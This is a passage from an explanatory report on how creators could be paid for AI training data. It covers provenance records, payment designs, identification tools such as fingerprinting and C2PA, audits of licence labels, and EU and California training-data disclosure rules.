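Some creators also object to training at any price. An illustrator may not want to help build a system that imitates illustrators, and a payment of $3 doesn't address that objection. Under Germany's approach, the illustrator can refuse if opt-outs work, while India's would remove that choice to give developers broader data. The case for removing it is weakest for works that developers can easily do without, such as one illustrator's pictures. It is stronger for a large archive with no good substitute, but the owner of such an archive is also the most able to negotiate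 a price.

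## What records of data origin does each design need?

Even a scheme with one official price requires knowing whom to pay, and schemes that tie payment to use require far more information. Provenance is the general name for records of where a data item came from, who owns it, the terms on which a developer took it and where the developer used it. Developers keep some of these records for their own purposes, but outsiders rarely see them.

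### Following one photograph

To pay a photographer for a picture, someone has to establish that a file is a copy of that picture, that the photographer owns the picture, and what terms applied when the developer took the file. They also have to establish that a particular model used the file and that some event then made a payment due.

Suppose a freelance photographer sells a picture of a lighthouse to a newspaper. The original file contains the photographer's name in its metadata, the descriptive information stored alongside the image. The newspaper shrinks the picture for its website, and its software drops the metadata. A travel blogger then takes a screenshot and posts it without a credit. A developer's crawler fetches both pages, and the developer's software detects the duplicate images and keeps only the blogger's.

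The developer now has an unlabelled picture of a lighthouse. The only way to identify it is to compare it with a register of known photographs. If the picture is in the register, its owner might be the photographer or the newspaper, depending on a contract the developer has never seen. The terms of use are also unclear, because the newspaper's site prohibited AI training and the blog had no terms. The developer's files may show that the picture was in a collection of images, but not whether it passed the last filters and reached a training run.

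What triggers a payment depends on the design. It might be the signing of a contract, or a customer generating an image influenced by the lighthouse picture.

If each of the five links held 90% of the time and failures were independent, the whole chain would hold about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The real figure might be higher because failures tend to occur together. For example, a file that has lost its metadata has usually lost both the owner's name and the terms.

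A charge per crawl avoids most of these problems because the money goes to whichever website delivered the page. That makes it easy to run, but in this case the blogger would earn money from the photographer's picture.

### From a levy to an attribution royalty

The table lists the designs roughly in order of how many records they need.

| Design | Records it needs | Who holds them | Who can check them |
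|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | The payer's sales or revenue; a register of owners for dividing the money | The payer and a collecting society | Public officials; owners can check their own entries |
| Lump sum | A contract and a list of the works in the collection | Buyer and seller | Buyer and seller; contributors only if the seller lets them |
| Per crawl | Each page delivered and its price at the time | The website and the payment service | The website |
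| Per answer | Each document retrieved for each answer | The AI company | An auditor with access to its logs |
| Revenue pool | Revenue, plus a count of uses for each work unless the shares are equal | The AI company | An auditor with access to its accounts and logs |
| Attribution royalty | Every item in training, its owner, the exact version of the model and an influence estimate for each output | The AI company and any attribution company it hires | Someone who can repeat the estimates |

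Any design that aims to pay contributors, including the levy, needs a register of owners unless a website or seller passes the money on.

Suppose an AI company uses ten million works and its chatbot gives a billion answers a year. To collect a levy, the government needs one revenue figure per year, and the collecting society needs a register of ten million works. A charge per crawl adds ten million log entries if the crawler fetches each work once. Payment per answer requires three billion entries a year if the chatbot retrieves three documents per answer.

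An attribution royalty could in principle require scoring every work for every answer, for a total of ten million billion scores. Keeping only the 100 highest scores for each answer would reduce this to 100 billion. The company would also have to keep the training data and every version of the model, or nobody could check the scores later. Wührl and colleagues point out that crediting a source for a particular output depends on knowing which datasets the model trained on.

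The levy needs so few records of data origin because it tolerates mistakes that an attribution royalty is supposed to avoid, such as paying for works that no developer copied.

### Tools for identifying works and their terms

Books have ISBNs, recordings have codes called ISRCs, and compositions have separate codes called ISWCs. As music's unmatched royalties show, someone still has to connect each code to the current owners. For works without a code, a web address is a poor substitute, because the page at an address can change and the same article can appear at many addresses.

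Music has a standard for recording contributors' names much earlier. Venable describes a format from the standards body DDEX that studios can use to tell the rest of the industry who took part in a session. This could help session musicians, whose names often get lost. Venable argues that capturing such facts at the start is better than reconstructing them after a release. That is good advice for new recordings, but it does little for the decades of existing ones that developers have already used.

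Fingerprinting software can identify a work without any label. It reduces a picture or recording to a short description that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the file, then searches a database for a match. Google's Content ID finds copyrighted material this way. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that fingerprints work independently of metadata, so one could probably identify the blogger's screenshot if the photographer had registered the original. But a match shows only that two files are alike. Two tourists at the same railing could take nearly identical pictures of the lighthouse, and a fingerprint wouldn't show who owns either one. Text fingerprints can also fail, because a rewritten article may share few phrases with the original.

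The best-known standard for signed metadata is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or editing program attaches a digitally signed list of statements about how the file was made and edited. Leica released the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and Adobe includes it in its editing software. The main weakness, according to the same survey, is that C2PA is optional and that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the metadata. The lighthouse picture would probably have lost its metadata on the newspaper's website, before the blogger saw it.

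Even when credentials survive, they don't establish who owns the file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds that C2PA makes only two security claims, that software can detect tampering with the credentials and that it can detect changes to the parts of the file that aren't exempt. If the blogger opened the screenshot in a program that adds credentials, the file could get a valid signature and a history that begins with the blogger.

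A watermark, a hidden signal in the image or sound itself, survives most processing and can contain a pointer to the missing credentials. *Media Integrity and Authentication* recommends using watermarks and credentials together. Someone has to add the watermark before the first copy circulates, so watermarking also helps mainly with new work.

Websites can post machine-readable terms in robots.txt or a format such as Really Simple Licensing. These terms apply to a web address and can change, so a developer that crawls for years would have to save the terms from each visit along with the page. Otherwise, neither side could later show what the site had allowed. If a blog copies a picture from the site, a crawler that collects the picture from the blog also won't find the original site's terms there.

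Finally, a dataset can come with a manifest, which lists its contents, sources and licences. The software industry has long used such lists for the components of a program, and two of its formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have versions for AI. Researchers have also proposed "datasheets", which describe what a dataset is for and how its creators collected it. All of these have a place for the licence, but they are useful only if the entry is correct.

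### How often the licence information is wrong

Licence information is often missing or wrong. In an early large audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), legal and AI experts traced 1,858 text datasets used to fine-tune language models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of those datasets had no explicit licence documentation and that some had labels more permissive than their sources justified.

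Jewitt and colleagues then checked whether the licences themselves were present. They studied Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models, and traced datasets into models and models into applications. They looked at permissive licences, which allow almost any use as long as users keep the licence text and the owner's copyright notice. Of 1,015 datasets with a permissive label, 96.5% lacked the full licence text, and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice.

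Only 27.59% of the models trained on a properly documented dataset kept its notice, and only 5.75% of applications kept the notice of a properly documented model. Programmers can do this paperwork, since 74.2% of the applications had complete documents for their own code.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026), by the same researchers, traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence. When the dataset had no declared licence, the model still had one in 88.8% of cases. A declared licence can therefore make the rights look settled when nobody ever established them.

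Licence restrictions rarely carried through from dataset to application. Permissive terms did so in 95.1% of the chains that began with them, but every category of licence with stricter obligations did so in fewer than 7%. Wukong100m, a dataset whose terms prohibit commercial use, had 89 models downstream, and none of them carried the restriction. The language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 1,656 applications use, has a permissive licence label. Of the 21 training datasets it lists, nine have no declared licence and three require anyone who adapts them to share the result on the same terms.

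These percentages exaggerate the number of separate mistakes, because one popular dataset can appear in thousands of chains. A missing restriction isn't always a breach of the law, since it is unsettled whether a model has to carry the terms of its training data. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model acquired a licence that its data lacked, so correcting a few famous datasets would help a lot.

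The audit could cover only the 7.1% of models on Hugging Face that declare their training data. Music models are somewhat better documented, though still not well. In the tables of *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), 43 of the 105 entries describe the data only as undisclosed, in-house or web-collected.

Payment raises a further problem that better labels wouldn't solve, because a dataset's licence covers the collection, not the works inside it. ImageNet, a picture collection that reaches 1,709 applications in the July audit, has no declared licence. Even if its compilers added a correct one, a payment system would still lack a record of who took each photograph.

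### What the law makes developers disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty began in August 2025 for new models, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. Officials could enforce it from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

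The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to name large public datasets and list the domains they scraped most, meaning the top 10% by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. For data licensed from rights holders, developers need only state that they have such licences and whether the data is text, images, audio or video.

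The Commission chose not to require the summary to list individual works, and the EU's AI Office won't check whether a model used any particular work. If a domain is missing from the summary's list of domains, the Commission recommends that developers tell its owner on request whether they scraped it, but this is voluntary. The mandatory parts of the summary also leave out documents that a model retrieves while answering, so the summary can't be used to work out payment per answer.

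Published summaries contain less than the template asks for. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists kinds of website in the space for scraped domains, such as academic repositories and document-sharing services, but no domain names. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, and it doesn't give the version. When asked whether it has commercial licences with rights holders, OpenAI ticked neither yes nor no. It added a box marked "Other" and explained that its partnerships may include rights to display content or access to archives.

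In AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), researchers at Trinity College Dublin report that no developer had identified the specific websites it crawled. Developers have at least begun to publish summaries. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) could find only five in January. By early December, the Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, while 46 other models that the Lab thinks need one had none.

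The Lab grades each summary on transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the summaries for two models from the French developer Pleias received an A+ on both. Regulators may apply a looser standard than the Lab, which wants fuller disclosure, but the Pleias summaries show that the template allows detailed answers.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. It requires only a "high-level summary" of the training data, covering 12 topics that include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it contains copyrighted material. Early filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were very general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures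 Under California Statute* (2026).

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long, covers all the company's systems together, and names no datasets or owners. It gives about 2018 as the start of data collection, whereas the European summary gives about March 2013 as the start of crawling for GPT-6 Astra. The earlier date may include pages that someone else collected, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The difference could matter a great deal to a photographer who changed a website's terms in 2016.

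Nobody could calculate a payment from either disclosure. The European template asks which of three ranges the amount of text falls in, and the middle range runs from a billion to ten trillion tokens. Applying India's proposed licence would require knowing the shares of text and music in the training data, and these ranges can't provide even that. The disclosures may still help owners who want to negotiate or sue. A publisher that found its domain on a list would have good reason to ask for a licence, but it wouldn't know which articles passed the filters.

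Another California proposal, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), would come much closer. As introduced, it would require developers to give copyright owners a list of their works used in training. An owner who didn't get one could sue for $1,000 per violation, or for actual damages if they were higher. Wu (2025) reports in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* that OpenAI's copyright counsel urged lawmakers at a December 2025 hearing not to require this kind of disclosure. He pointed to the company's growing number of partnerships with copyright holders, but these are little help to copyright holders who aren't partners.

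### Co-owners, synthetic data and withdrawals

Some works would be hard to pay for even with a complete list of training data. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* notes that records and audits don't by themselves determine who should be paid. Suppose three people wrote a song and register shares of 50%, 40% and 30%, a total of 120%. The payer can hold the money until they agree, or divide each claim by 1.2 and pay them about 42%, 33% and 25%. Scaling the claims pays people sooner, but it rewards whoever exaggerated. Paying for a forum page can be harder still, because 40 people may each own a paragraph of it.

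Synthetic data, which developers generate with AI models, leaves another gap in the records. Suppose model A trains on the lighthouse photograph and then generates pictures that another developer uses to train model B. B may have learned something from the photograph through A, but even a complete list of B's training data wouldn't include the photograph.

A payment scheme could deal with this by making B's developer pass on part of its payments. If 40% of B's training data came from A, 40% of B's pool could go to A's contributors, in whatever proportions A's developer already uses. If model C then took 40% of its data from B, A's contributors would get 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of C's pool. This share shrinks with each generation, and the payments depend on every earlier developer having kept its records. Without such a rule, developers could use synthetic data to reduce what they owe, as they might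 under India's plan.

The European template usefully asks developers to name the models that generated their synthetic data. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, along with internal and third-party models that it doesn't name. But GPT-5.6 comes in several versions, and the AI Accountability Lab has found a summary for Luna and none for Sol or Terra. Someone might therefore be unable to trace the data back even one generation. Zhang wants future influence estimates to cover training on other models' outputs. If those estimates could be made reliable, there would be no need to pass on a fixed percentage.

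Contributors may also want to withdraw work after training. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated with a permissive licence that its compilers had no right to grant. *Don't Trust the Label* recounts how a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. That made the books harder to download but didn't change any model already trained on them. Few models on Hugging Face declare their data, so a withdrawal notice also wouldn't reach most of the developers who should act on it.

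A scheme that allows works to be withdrawn needs a dated record of which training runs used each one. If the photographer withdraws the lighthouse picture on March 1, the developer should leave it out of later runs, but payments for earlier models could continue as long as those models earn money.

A developer that deletes a picture can keep a "hash", a short code calculated from the file, as evidence that the picture was in a training run. That would be enough for a flat payment. But estimating the picture's influence on new outputs normally requires the picture itself, so a contributor who insists on deletion might have to give up an attribution royalty.

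### Could an auditor keep the records?

Developers object that their choice of data is a trade secret. Elon Musk's xAI sued over California's law in December 2025, arguing that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

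xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments on November 18 but had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The company says even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that it wants only general descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

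A complete list of training data would reveal which pages a developer kept and how often it repeated them, and developers spend heavily on those decisions. A general summary would reveal little of this, but most payment designs need the complete list.

The cost of keeping such a list is a weaker objection. Suppose a developer stores 200 bytes for each document, enough for a hash, a web address and a date. For the 38.7 billion documents that survived Olmo 3's first filters, the list would take up about 7.7 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Finding the owners would cost far more, about $33 billion at the MLC's cost per work, but that doesn't excuse developers from recording what they used. Reconstructing the list for a model trained years ago could also be difficult, and the European rules let developers of older models leave gaps if they explain them.

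A trusted auditor could hold the list without publishing it. Zhang suggests that AI companies and data providers could maintain a joint database with auditing functions, and that public institutions should check the results. The photographer would submit the lighthouse picture. The auditor would search the list for its fingerprint and reply that two models had trained on it, without revealing the rest of the data to rivals.

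The auditor would have to limit who can ask. Otherwise, a competitor could submit every page in Common Crawl and use the answers to work out how the developer filters its data. The auditor could let people ask only about works they own, but it would still need a register of owners to verify their claims.

An auditor also can't find a work that the developer left off the list. A newspaper's server log can't show whether an article was used in training, because it records only crawls. Having the auditor's software record each file as the training system reads it would be more reliable, but this requires access to the developer's computers during training and can't be done for existing models.

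An auditor would be especially useful to contributors whose work reaches developers through an intermediary. The Commission asks for few details about licensed data because the rights holders signed the contracts and already know what is in them. But a photographer whose agency sold a whole archive didn't sign anything with the developer. The auditor could tell the photographer which deals included a particular picture, and the agency and developer could still keep the price confidential.
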